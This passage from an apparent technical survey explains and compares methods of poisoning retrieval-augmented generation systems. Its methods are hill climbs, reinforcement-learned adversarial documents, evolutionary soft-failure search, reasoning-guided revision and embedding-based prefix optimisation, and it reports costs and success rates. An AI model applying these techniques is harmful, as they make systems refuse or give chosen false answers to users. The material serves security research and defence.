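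| Dataset | Reason given in the target refusal | Hill climb | Instruction | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Lack of information | 53% | 82% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | Possible harm | 56% | 57% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | False or misleading | 52% | 42% | 24% |
| MS MARCO | Lack of information | 51% | 70% | 33% |
| MS MARCO | Possible harm | 50% | 42% | 17% |
| MS MARCO | False or misleading | 46% | 35% | 20% |

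The instruction is the best choice on these systems for an attacker who only wants the question to go unanswered. It jams more queries than the hill climb when the refusal cites a lack of information, and it takes one insertion instead of thousands. The generators followed instructions to refuse on grounds of harm or falsehood less often, while the hill climb worked about half the time with every refusal. The hill climb is most useful against systems that tend not to follow instructions in retrieved documents.

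The auxiliary model produces more natural text than the hill climb but jams far fewer queries. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as the auxiliary model halved the jamming rate on average, because Claude often wrote an ordinary, informative paragraph about the subject. GPT-4 sometimes recognised the purpose of the request and refused.

### Are safer models easier to jam?

Llama-2-7b was the easiest generator to jam, yet it ranked highly on several safety benchmarks. DecodingTrust, whose measures include toxicity, privacy and robustness, rated it the most trustworthy of the three 7-billion-parameter models that Shafran and colleagues compared. SALAD-bench and ALERT also ranked it safest or joint safest. Only SafetyBench ranked it below other models, placing it behind Llama-2-13b and Vicuna-13b throughout, and behind Vicuna-7b in some tests.

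Shafran and colleagues suggest that models trained to avoid unsafe answers refuse more readily, and that jamming exploits this. They argue that resistance to jamming should be a separate measure of safety. Their results support this, since the most vulnerable model ranked at or near the top on three of the four benchmarks.

The evidence that safer models are generally easier to jam is weaker. The DecodingTrust comparison covers only three models, and it uses a different fine-tuned version of Mistral from the one that was attacked. Vicuna-7b also ranks above Mistral on ALERT but below it on SALAD-bench. The pattern therefore depends mostly on Llama-2, whose developers may have made it unusually cautious.

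### Training a model to write the documents

The hill climb starts from scratch for every query. Xi and colleagues' method, RIPRAG, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write adversarial documents. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The documents are meant to make the target system give a chosen false answer rather than a refusal.

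The model writes one or more documents for each question. The attacker inserts them, asks the question and checks whether the system gives the false answer. The reward for a document is

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\, r_{\text{suc}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{sim}}$$

Here r_suc is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ balances the two terms. The attacker computes r_sim without the target system. It depends on BM25, which measures how well the words of a document match a query, and on whether the document contains the false answer. A cap on this reward stops the model from raising it indefinitely by repeating words from the question.

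The second term is there for early training, when most documents fail. If every document receives a reward of 0, the reward doesn't show which ones came closer to succeeding. The hill climb avoids the same problem by measuring how similar each answer is to the refusal.

Xi and colleagues also changed how the training compares rewards. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output with other outputs for the same question. Suppose the model writes four documents for each of two questions, and all four fail on one question and succeed on the other. Every document then does exactly as well as the others for its question, so r_suc gives the model nothing to learn from. RIPRAG compares rewards across the whole batch of questions:

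$$\hat{A} = \frac{\mathcal{R} - \text{mean}(\mathcal{R})}{\text{std}(\mathcal{R})}$$

If we count only r_suc, the rewards in this example have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The failed documents get a value of −1 and the successful ones +1, so the model learns to write more like the successful ones. Some of the difference in values may only reflect that one question was easier to attack.

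Xi and colleagues tested RIPRAG on a system that combined two embedding models with a reranker, a model that rescores the retrieved documents. With one document per question, the system gave the false answer for 49% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset and generator. Zou and colleagues' black-box attack, which uses no feedback, achieved 15% to 59%. DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp was the most resistant generator, with RIPRAG rates of 49% to 55%.

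They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These tests used Qwen3-8B as the generator, a simpler retriever and three documents per question:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RIPRAG | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Without the success reward | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| Without the similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| With rewards compared within each question | 17% | 61% | 14% |
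| Zou and colleagues' black-box attack | 52% | 75% | 48% |

The success reward is the only part of the training that uses the target's answers. It added 58 points on MS MARCO but only six on HotpotQA, where almost all of the success came from training that needed no access to the target.

Xi and colleagues say that training typically takes "hundreds to thousands" of cycles of inserting documents and querying the system, but they don't report an exact budget. These cycles train a model on many questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 5,100 queries that the hill climb uses for one document. If the trained model worked on new questions, the average number of cycles per question could become very small. But Xi and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions, and they warn that the model may not generalise to types of question absent from its training.

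The trained model learned to repeat the question in the document, as Zou and colleagues do by hand, and to use techniques that resemble prompt injection. In one example, it wrote a document that correctly gave the birth years of two writers, 1859 and 1933, and then stated that the writer born in 1933 was born first.

### Searching for uninformative answers

A refusal is easy to notice, even if the user doesn't suspect an attack. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) aim for what they call a soft failure, a fluent response that discusses the subject without answering the question. In the museum example, the system might describe the museum at length and then say that sources disagree about its opening hours.

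Their method, DEJA, replaces the similarity score with a rating of how useful the answer is. GPT-4.1 mini rates each answer from 1 to 5 for whether it solves the problem, how specific its facts are and how much information it contains. Ratings below 2 count as refusals, and ratings from 2 to 3.5 count as soft failures. The search aims for a rating of 3. If u is the rating, it tries to minimise

$$D(u) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,|u-3| & \text{if } u > 3.5 \\ |u-3| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

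Suppose three documents lead to answers rated 4.6, 3.4 and 1.5, with distances of 2.4, 0.4 and 1.5. The search ranks the document that led to the vague answer first, the one that caused a refusal second, and the one that left the answer useful last.

DEJA also changes whole passages instead of single tokens. An auxiliary language model chooses one of six themes, such as conflicting sources or outdated information, and writes an introduction that links the query to it. It then writes five versions of the rest of the document. In each generation, the program rates the answer that each version produces and keeps the versions with the best ratings. The auxiliary model writes new versions by making small edits, combining two versions, trying a new angle or correcting a fault the judge identified. The search ends after ten generations, or earlier if a rating comes within 0.1 of the target.

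On Llama-2-7b, this took an average of 3.1 to 4.6 generations, depending on the dataset. Each generation tests 5 to 10 versions, so an average search calls the target generator about 15 to 46 times, and a full search at most 100 times. The judge rates each answer, which adds about as many calls again. This appears to take at least a hundred times fewer calls than the hill climb, but the calls may not be equivalent. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, as written, passes each version straight to the generator without searching the collection. An attacker would therefore need direct access to the generator, or would have to insert every version into the collection, as in the hill climb.

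With GTR-base as the embedding model, DEJA caused soft failures for 82% to 92% of queries on Natural Questions, 94% to 98% on FiQA (a dataset of financial questions) and 80% to 82% on HotpotQA. The generators were Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b and Mistral-7b. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents from five to six during attacks so that the adversarial document didn't displace a clean one. With two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, the rate was 41% to 54% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When they optimised and tested documents on the same proprietary model, the rate was 76% for GPT-4.1 mini, 94% for Gemini-2.5 Flash and 58% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

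Zhang and colleagues also adapted Shafran and colleagues' hill climb to cause soft failures. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7b, it succeeded for only 39% of queries, against 92% for DEJA. It caused refusals for another 33%, which this measure doesn't count as successes. For an attacker who only wanted useless answers, refusals would count too, and the success rates would be 72% for the hill climb and 93% for DEJA. Zhang and colleagues warn that the original method was designed for a different goal.

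GPT-4.1 mini's ratings both guide the search and determine whether the attack succeeded, so the search could find answers that the model rates as vague but people find useful. To check this, four graduate students rated 50 answers from each dataset on the same scale. The success rates based on their ratings were within 2.5 points of the automatic ones. On Natural Questions, using four language models as judges gave success rates between 81% and 91%. The exact rate depends on the judge, but the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of GPT-4.1 mini's ratings.

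Much of the method's success does not depend on its evolutionary search. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7b, documents written in one attempt, without the search, caused soft failures for 73% of queries with GTR-base and 74% with Contriever. The full method raised these rates to 81% and 85%.

### Revising one document with feedback

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer attempts, but its attacker sees more than the system's answers. The attack targets reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The attacker can read this reasoning and see which documents the system retrieved, though Song and colleagues still call the setting black-box.

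The attacker first asks the target a few questions to learn how it usually organises its reasoning. A second language model, Kimi K2, then writes a document that imitates this structure and supports a chosen false answer. The attacker inserts the document, asks the question and can then tell which part of the attack failed. If the system didn't retrieve the document, Kimi K2 makes it more relevant to the query. If the system retrieved the document but gave a different answer, Kimi K2 looks in the reasoning for the evidence the target relied on and adds an argument against it. In the museum example, the target might have relied on the museum's own page, so Kimi K2 could add an argument that the page was out of date.

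There are at most three rounds of revision, so each question needs about four insertions and queries, plus the initial questions about the target's reasoning. The rates below are for 100 questions per dataset, with one document per question:

| Target | MS MARCO, first draft → revised | Natural Questions, first draft → revised | HotpotQA, first draft → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% → 67% | 28% → 66% | 39% → 75% |
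| Qwen3 | 40% → 71% | 34% → 74% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM4.5 | 29% → 59% | 21% → 52% | 39% → 71% |

The 59% for GLM4.5 may be an error. Song and colleagues report that the system retrieved 92% of the revised documents and that 56.5% of those changed the answer, which would give 52%.

Most of the improvement came from making the documents more persuasive. For DeepSeek-R1 on MS MARCO, revision raised the retrieval rate from 73% to 90%, and the share of retrieved documents that changed the answer from 48% to 74%. Better retrieval alone would have raised overall success from 35% to 43%, but with more persuasive text it reached 67%.

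Song and colleagues also compared their method with PoisonedRAG on two smaller models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first draft scored 53%, against 58% for PoisonedRAG, and revision raised it to 72%. On a version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first draft scored 56%, against 51% for PoisonedRAG, and revision raised it to 74%. The advantage therefore comes mainly from feedback, which PoisonedRAG didn't receive. PoisonedRAG might improve as much if the attacker revised its documents the same way, but the researchers left this for future work.

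### How do the costs compare?

| Work | Goal | What the attacker sees | Reported or implied budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | Refusal | Answers | About 5,100 insertions and queries per document, at most 32,000 | 28–73% |
| Xi and colleagues | Chosen false answer | Answers | "Hundreds to thousands" of cycles to train a model | 49–100% with one document and the complex retriever |
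| Zhang and colleagues | Uninformative answer | Answers | About 15–46 generator calls per document, at most 100 | 80–98% with GTR-base |
| Song and colleagues | Chosen false answer | Answers, reasoning and retrieved documents | About 4 insertions and queries per document, plus initial questions | 52–80% |

These budgets can't be compared directly, because the methods count different things, have different goals and target different generators. For example, a vague answer may be easier to cause than a specific false one. The three later methods also use a language model to write the documents, and the count of calls to the target excludes the computation this requires.

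This help from a language model probably explains much of the fall in the number of queries. A hill climb that starts from exclamation marks has to use the target's answers to find out, one token at a time, which words have any effect. A language model can write a relevant and plausible document before the first query, and can then rewrite whole arguments in response to a single answer. If a system re-indexed its collection every hour, an attacker would need four hours for four attempts and seven months for an average hill climb.

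## How is a document optimised by querying an embedding model?

An attacker with access to an embedding model can score drafts without inserting them into the target's collection, and then insert only the finished document. The attacker sends the expected query and a draft to the model, receives a vector for each and computes their cosine similarity. The attacker can then prefer a draft that scores 0.45 to one that scores 0.40, even if both are far too low for retrieval. A RAG system's answer doesn't show how close an unretrieved draft came to retrieval.

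These scores are reliable only if the attacker knows, or has correctly guessed, which embedding model the target uses. They also don't measure how the document affects the generator, so the search improves only the part of the document meant to get it retrieved.

### The cross-entropy search

Chang and colleagues keep the answer part fixed and search for a short prefix to put in front of it. If E is the embedding model, q the query, D the answer part and x the prefix, they try to maximise

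$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

where ∥ means joining two texts end to end. They use the cross-entropy method, an existing technique that researchers first developed for simulating rare events. For each position in the prefix, the program stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. All tokens start out equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. The program draws 5,000 prefixes of ten tokens, choosing the token at each position independently.
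2. It attaches each prefix to the answer part and computes f.
3. It keeps the best fifth, which is 1,000 prefixes.
4. It shifts the probabilities at each position towards the tokens that occur there in the best prefixes.

If p is a token's current probability at some position and p̂ is its share of the best prefixes at that position, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\hat{p}$$

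The smoothing parameter α is 0.55. Suppose the token "museum" has a probability of 0.001 at the first position, and 20% of the best prefixes start with it. Its new probability is 0.45 × 0.001 + 0.55 × 0.20, or about 0.11. In the next round, about 550 of the 5,000 prefixes will start with "museum", up from about five. If "museum" then starts 60% of the best prefixes, its probability rises to 0.38. A token that appears in none of the best prefixes loses 55% of its probability each round. After 30 rounds, the program returns the best prefix.

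### How many evaluations does the search need?

The cross-entropy search uses 150,000 evaluations, from thirty rounds of 5,000 prefixes. An exhaustive greedy search would go through the positions one by one, trying every token in the vocabulary at each and keeping the best. For ten positions, that takes about 305,000 evaluations with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and 500,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000. The cross-entropy search needs about half as many evaluations in the first case and less than a third in the second, partly because it tests ten positions at once and partly because it never tries many of the tokens at a given position. In the first round, 5,000 prefixes can cover at most a tenth of a 50,000-token vocabulary at each position.

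The whole search cost $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and $0.76 with Alibaba Cloud's text-embedding-v4, the most expensive model that Chang and colleagues tested. With downloadable models, a search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. Each evaluation embeds the whole document, and commercial providers usually charge by the token, so a much longer answer part would raise the price roughly in proportion.

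This is about 30 times as many evaluations as Shafran and colleagues' average hill climb, but the attacker inserts a document only once, so slow re-indexing hardly delays the attack.

An attacker who doesn't know the competition level can't tell when to stop. On MS MARCO, more rounds and more samples per round both raised the similarity. Keeping a smaller share of the prefixes also tended to help, while changing α made little difference.

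### How often does the document reach the top five?

Chang and colleagues tested the search on eleven datasets from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. They used 100 queries from each dataset, with GTE-ModernBERT as the embedding model and the unrelated command to reply "Yes" as the answer part. The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank with ten tokens, where a document scores 1 for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the top five.

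| Dataset | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.97 |
| DBPedia | 45.8% | 91.4% | 100.0% | 0.97 |
| SciFact | 77.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100.0% | 0.90 |
| SciDocs | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100.0% | 0.88 |
| FEVER | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% | 0.63 |
| Natural Questions | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% | 0.83 |
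| FiQA | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% | 0.87 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% | 0.69 |
| ArguAna | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% | 0.40 |
| MS MARCO | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% | 0.55 |
| Average | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% | 0.78 |

Success depends heavily on prefix length. Three tokens were usually too few, and on TREC-COVID even five almost always failed. ArguAna and MS MARCO were still difficult with ten tokens, but with about 15, success rates on both typically exceeded 80%.

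Reaching the top five is also easier than ranking first. On FEVER, the document reached the top five for almost every query, but its mean reciprocal rank was 0.63, so it ranked first for at most about 54% of them. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 50% on MS MARCO and 31% on ArguAna.

When the answer part is already about the query's subject, the prefix doesn't need to raise the similarity as much. In the PoisonedRAG set-up on Natural Questions, a copied question led Llama-2-7B to give the false answer 58% of the time. A two-token prefix did equally well, and a single token reached 50%. In the Enron email test with GPT-4o, replacing the copied question with a ten-token prefix raised retrieval of the self-spreading text from 56% to 100%, although the copied questions were longer, at 11 to 20 tokens. The prefix increased the average similarity from 0.70 to 0.77, and using both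 the prefix and the question increased it to 0.81.

The attack also works when the query is an image. Chang and colleagues tested it on a system that finds captions for images, using 20 query images and 25,000 captions. With a five-token prefix, their text ranked first for all 20 images.

There is less evidence for the other embedding models. Chang and colleagues describe retrieval as near 100% "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models", but they tested the eleven datasets with one model and the eight models on one dataset, FiQA. That covers 18 of the 88 possible combinations, and FiQA isn't one of the difficult datasets. The results for the eight models are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on about ten queries. Seven models scored 100% and OpenAI's scored 90%. The attack works on many kinds of embedding model, including commercial ones, but we can't tell from these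 figures which is the most resistant.

### Is the search guaranteed to find a good prefix?

Chang and colleagues state a theorem about their method. It assumes that the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for the token at each position:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees a prefix whose score is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds required is proportional to log |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and the number of samples per round is proportional to log(1/δ). The constants depend on the tolerance, the prefix length and how much better the good tokens are than the rest. Each update makes good tokens more probable because prefixes containing them are more likely to be among the best fifth. If a token's probability grows by at least a fixed factor every round, it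 becomes large within a logarithmic number of rounds.

The theorem can't be correct as stated. Suppose the prefix has one token, and only one of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary raises the score. The other tokens' scores don't indicate which one it is, so any method has to try about 25,000 tokens on average. Doubling the vocabulary would double this number, but the value of the theorem's formula would barely increase. The proof shows at most that a good token's *expected* probability grows. That average includes the rare runs that draw the token early, while most runs with so few samples would never draw it.

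The proof sketch in the full version of the paper also reverses an inequality. It uses Markov's inequality to set an upper limit on the share of prefixes that pass the cut-off, but the inequality gives a lower limit here. The cut-off for the best fifth is normally above the average score, and in that case the supposed upper limit is negative, although the true share is 20%.

None of this affects the experimental results. With 5,000 samples per round instead of a handful, the search can find good tokens as long as they aren't extremely rare, and its success on most datasets suggests they aren't.

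### Do the effects of tokens add up?

The theorem's assumption is also doubtful. Chang and colleagues justify it by noting that many embedding models pool their token vectors, which makes the result less sensitive to word order. They cite *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates this with the question "Which animal is the fastest?" Reversing its words hardly lowered its similarity to the original, while deleting "animal" or "fastest" lowered it much more than deleting "is" or "the".

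But a score can ignore word order and still depend on how tokens combine. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 1), and the embedding model simply adds the vectors of two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1):

| Prefix | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (2, 0) | 0.71 |
| A B | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| B A | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| B B | (0, 2) | 0.71 |

Changing the second token from A to B raises the score when the first token is A and lowers it when the first token is B, so the tokens' contributions do not simply add up. This happens because cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector. With the dot product, the contributions in this example would add up exactly.

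Chang and colleagues also argue that, even when token vectors simply add, it is NP-hard to decide whether any prefix can pass a given similarity threshold, so no known method solves every case quickly. In their construction, the query has the vector (s, s), the answer part has (0, s), and each token adds a whole number to the first coordinate. The document matches the query perfectly only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly s, and finding such numbers is a well-known hard problem. If the scores added instead of the vectors, the problem would be easy, because the attacker could choose the best token for each position separately, and the greedy search would be certain to find the best prefix. The hardness result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out finding good prefixes for ordinary queries.

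An experiment on FiQA shows how much the position of the tokens matters in real models. Chang and colleagues took finished ten-token prefixes and scattered their tokens at random through the document:

| Embedding model | Tokens together at the start | Tokens scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 91% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 100% | 90% |
| Voyage (voyage-3.5-lite) | 100% | 88% |
| Alibaba Cloud (text-embedding-v4) | 100% | 86% |
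| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 100% | 68% |
| Contriever (MS MARCO version) | 100% | 22% |
| OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small) | 90% | 6% |

For most of the models, the tokens kept much of their effect wherever they were placed, but for Contriever and OpenAI's model they lost most of it. Pooling doesn't explain the difference. Contriever averages its token vectors but was among the most sensitive to position, while the Qwen3 models use only the last token's vector and were much less sensitive.

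The search also found good prefixes for Contriever and OpenAI's model, so it can work even when token position matters. It learns separate probabilities for each position and scores the tokens in those positions. When Chang and colleagues optimised tokens for the end of the document instead, they still achieved 60% retrieval on OpenAI's model.

A prefix optimised for one answer part also works with others. When Chang and colleagues attached one to randomly chosen texts of different lengths, the similarity to the query rose each time, in one case from about −0.1 to 0.76. An attacker can therefore change the answer part without running a new search, although the new document may score somewhat lower than one optimised from scratch.

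### Searching for passages that match many queries

The prefix search targets one known query. Wang and colleagues' method, DIGA, carries out the query-agnostic attack of Zhong and colleagues using embedding access instead of gradients. It divides a sample of queries into groups and writes one 50-token passage for each group. A passage's average similarity to the queries in its group depends on their average vector, so that vector is the passage's target.

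DIGA is a genetic algorithm. It starts with passages of random tokens, choosing tokens that are distinctive of particular documents more often than words such as "the". In each generation, it keeps the passages closest to the target vector, swaps the ends of pairs of passages and replaces some tokens, mostly the less distinctive ones. Swapping the ends makes sense only if word order matters little, which is why Wang and colleagues studied whether it does.

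They compared DIGA with HotFlip, the gradient-based method that Zhong and colleagues adapted, and with Vec2Text, a model trained to turn a vector back into text. The table gives success at 20 with 50 inserted passages and GTR-base as the embedding model:

| Dataset | DIGA | Vec2Text | HotFlip (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 44.3% | 38.7% | 71.2% |
| SciDocs | 20.3% | 26.5% | 14.3% |
| FiQA | 14.3% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
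| Natural Questions | 5.2% | 4.3% | 9.6% |

On three of the four datasets, DIGA succeeded on a little more than half as many queries as HotFlip and took about a seventh to a ninth of the time. SciDocs is the exception, but it has no separate training queries, so Wang and colleagues built and tested the passages on the same ones. These success rates are far below those for a single known query, even though the attacker inserts 50 passages instead of one. When they built the passages from one dataset's queries and tested them on another's, the success rate never exceeded 2%.

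### Does DeRAG change the document or the query?

*DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) also searches for short strings of tokens without using gradients, but it adds the string to the user's query to promote an existing, irrelevant document, which it leaves unchanged. The attacker therefore has to alter what the user sends, for instance through a prompt template that other people copy, because adding a document to the collection is not enough.

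DeRAG uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate suffixes and builds new ones from the differences between existing ones. If a, b and c are the vectors of tokens from three suffixes, the program computes

$$m = a + F\,(b - c)$$

where F controls the size of the change, and replaces m with the nearest real token. It mixes some of these new tokens into an existing suffix and keeps the result if it is at least as good. To judge this, it measures how far the target document falls short of the k-th best score:

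$$L(s) = \max\big\{0,\ \tau_k(q \,\|\, s) - \cos\big(E(q \,\|\, s),\, E(t)\big)\big\}$$

Here s is the suffix, t is the target document and τ_k is the k-th best score in the collection for the altered query. The search can stop when L reaches 0, because the document is then among the top k. Changing the query changes the score of every document, so the program has to recompute τ_k for each suffix. The attacker therefore needs the collection's vectors or its retrieval scores, and Chang and colleagues' attacker has neither.

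The version of DeRAG that adds tokens one at a time placed the target document in the top ten for 57% of queries on SciFact, 52% on FiQA and 52% on FEVER, using two to three tokens on average. On MS MARCO it succeeded for every query, but a random suffix also succeeded for 76% of them. Wang and Yu used only 1,000 documents from each dataset and a basic version of BERT that had not been trained for search, so the results are weak evidence about modern embedding models. They are not direct evidence about adversarial documents either, because Wang and Yu did not test the search on optimising a document, though it could in principle do so.

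### Can a program learn from ranks alone?

Some attackers may see the order of the search results but not the vectors. The clearest evidence on what a program can learn from ranks comes from research that isn't adversarial. Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to rewrite documents so that people can find them more easily. The model might, for example, add comments to code that describe what a function does. Their method, DocOpt, needs only the ranks of the results.

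The reward is the change in nDCG@5, a measure of ranking quality, when the rewritten document replaces the old version. If only one document is relevant to a query and its rank is r, this measure is

$$\text{nDCG@5} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if } r \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rewrite that moves the document from second to first place raises the measure from 0.63 to 1, so the reward is 0.37. Moving it from ninth to sixth place gets no reward, because the measure only counts the top five. Training compares the rewards of several versions of each document, so the model learns nothing when none of them changes the top five.

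Similarity scores gave no real advantage over ranks when Uzan and colleagues compared the two on three code-search datasets, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Without training, the language model's rewrites gave an average nDCG@5 of 75.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the reward counted only queries for which the document was relevant, training raised this to 76.1 with similarity scores and 76.0 with ranks. When the reward also discouraged matches with irrelevant queries, the averages were 76.4 with similarity scores and 77.3 with ranks. The first comparison is closer to an attack, because an attacker usually cares only about the target queries.

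In these experiments, however, the starting document was already relevant to the query. Such documents often rank near the top, where small improvements change their rank. An unrelated command may start thousands of places down, where no small change would move it into the top five. Ranks would be more useful to an attacker who could see the whole list, or who started with a copy of the query or a text on the same subject.

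Much of the benefit also came from the language model's general ability to describe a document. Across code and scanned pages, rewriting without training raised the score for text-embedding-3-small from 58.4 to 64.2, and training raised it further, to 67.9. On a collection of more than 500,000 natural-language documents, the full method improved the same embedding model's score only from 16.5 to 16.7.

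The training needs example queries that match each document. On the scanned pages, training with real queries raised the score from 53.3 to 57.7. When Uzan and colleagues used invented queries instead, the score rose only to 54.3. An attacker who had to guess the queries might also lose much of the benefit.

Preparing the rewriting model for one code dataset cost about $2, including embedding fees. The cost was this low because Uzan and colleagues had a copy of the collection and could compute the ranks on their own index. An attacker who could see ranks only on the target system would have to insert every version of a document and wait for the system to index it, as in the hill climb.

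## Does a document optimised for one embedding model work on another?

The cross-entropy search and DIGA both need vectors from the target system's embedding model. An attacker who doesn't know which model that is can run either method on a surrogate model and insert the resulting document unchanged. This is called direct transfer, and published tests of it have produced conflicting results. In two studies, documents built for one embedding model almost never worked on another. In a third, a short prefix built for one model got a document into another model's top five results for 61% of queries on average.

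### How do gradients guide the choice of tokens?

The documents in the two negative studies were generated with HotFlip, a gradient-based method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for attacking text classifiers. Zhong and colleagues later adapted it to search.

An embedding model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and computes the document's vector from these. With the model's weights, a program can calculate the gradient of the similarity score at one position in the document. The gradient shows which way the token embedding there would have to move to raise the score fastest. If g is the gradient, e the current token's embedding and e′ a replacement's, the swap changes the score by approximately

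$$(e' - e)\cdot g$$

Suppose the gradient at some position is (0.5, −0.2) and the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.5):

| Replacement | Token embedding | Predicted change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "hours" | (1.0, 0.1) | +0.48 |
| "ticket" | (0.4, 0.4) | +0.12 |
| "bus" | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.45 |

The program can rank the whole vocabulary this way without running the model on each candidate. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the program then tests the top-ranked candidates (usually 100) on the model. If the best of these raises the score, the program keeps it. It then moves to another random position.

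GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimiser, follows the same scheme with three changes. It averages the gradient over 50 versions of the text that each differ by one random token, which makes the estimate less dependent on the current wording. It considers replacements at 20 positions per round instead of one. It also discards any candidate whose tokens change when the program converts them to text and back.

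The last change matters because an attacker inserts text, which the model may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason Zhong and colleagues' method often did badly in their tests. For single known queries, its passages reached the top ten on GTR-T5 only 27% of the time, while GASLITE's always did. In a test on questions about Harry Potter, GASLITE succeeded for 85% of the queries. Success fell to 81% when it replaced one token per round, 74% without the conversion check and 71% without the averaging.

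GASLITE also gets much closer to a known query than query repetition does. With an unrelated message attached, its average cosine similarity to the query on MiniLM was 0.97, against 0.62 for a copied query. All of these figures were measured on the model the attacker optimised against.

### Passages built for unseen queries

Zhong and colleagues showed that their passages worked on other collections but didn't test them on other embedding models. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) ran that test in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. They first repeated the original attack, then sped it up by comparing each passage with the average vector of a batch of queries instead of with every query separately. This cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

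Li and colleagues largely reproduced the attack's results. With 50 adversarial passages in the Natural Questions collection, the success rate at 20 on Contriever was 99% in the original paper, in the repetition and in the faster version. On ANCE, another embedding model, the three rates were 34%, 35% and 43%. On the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, a single passage succeeded for 48% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect that the 0.5% is a misprint.

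They then tested transfer between seven embedding models. They optimised 10 or 50 passages against each model, inserted them into Natural Questions and measured how often at least one appeared in the other models' top 20 results for queries the attacker hadn't seen. Most of the transfer rates were 0.0%, and the rest were minimal. Passages also transferred poorly on MS MARCO. The seven models included two versions of Contriever and two of DPR, so even a close relationship between models wasn't enough for the passages to transfer well.

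Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, ran a similar test on larger and newer models. Six of their eight embedding models are adapted from large language models, while Contriever and BGE-M3 have the older, smaller design. The table shows how often 50 passages reached the top 20 on the model they were built for:

| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
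|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the newer models were hard to attack even with full access to their weights. Larger models may be harder to attack, since the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to 11% on the largest.

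The researchers tested each set of passages on the other seven models, and the success rate was below 1% in all 168 combinations of source, target and dataset. Not all of these results are evidence about transfer, because seven of the 24 sets of passages succeeded for fewer than 1% of queries even on the model they were optimised for. GTE's passages, for example, did not succeed on any model.

The better evidence comes from passages that succeeded on the model they were optimised for. Contriever's passages succeeded for 89% to 99% of queries on Contriever, and on HotpotQA, BGE-M3's succeeded for 55% on BGE-M3 and Linq's for 44% on Linq. None of these sets reached 1% on any other model. Contriever's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Contriever ranks by dot product and its passages succeed partly because their vectors are very long, which doesn't help on a model that ranks by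 cosine similarity. Passages from the other seven models almost never worked on Contriever, which was unexpected because it was by far the easiest model to attack directly.

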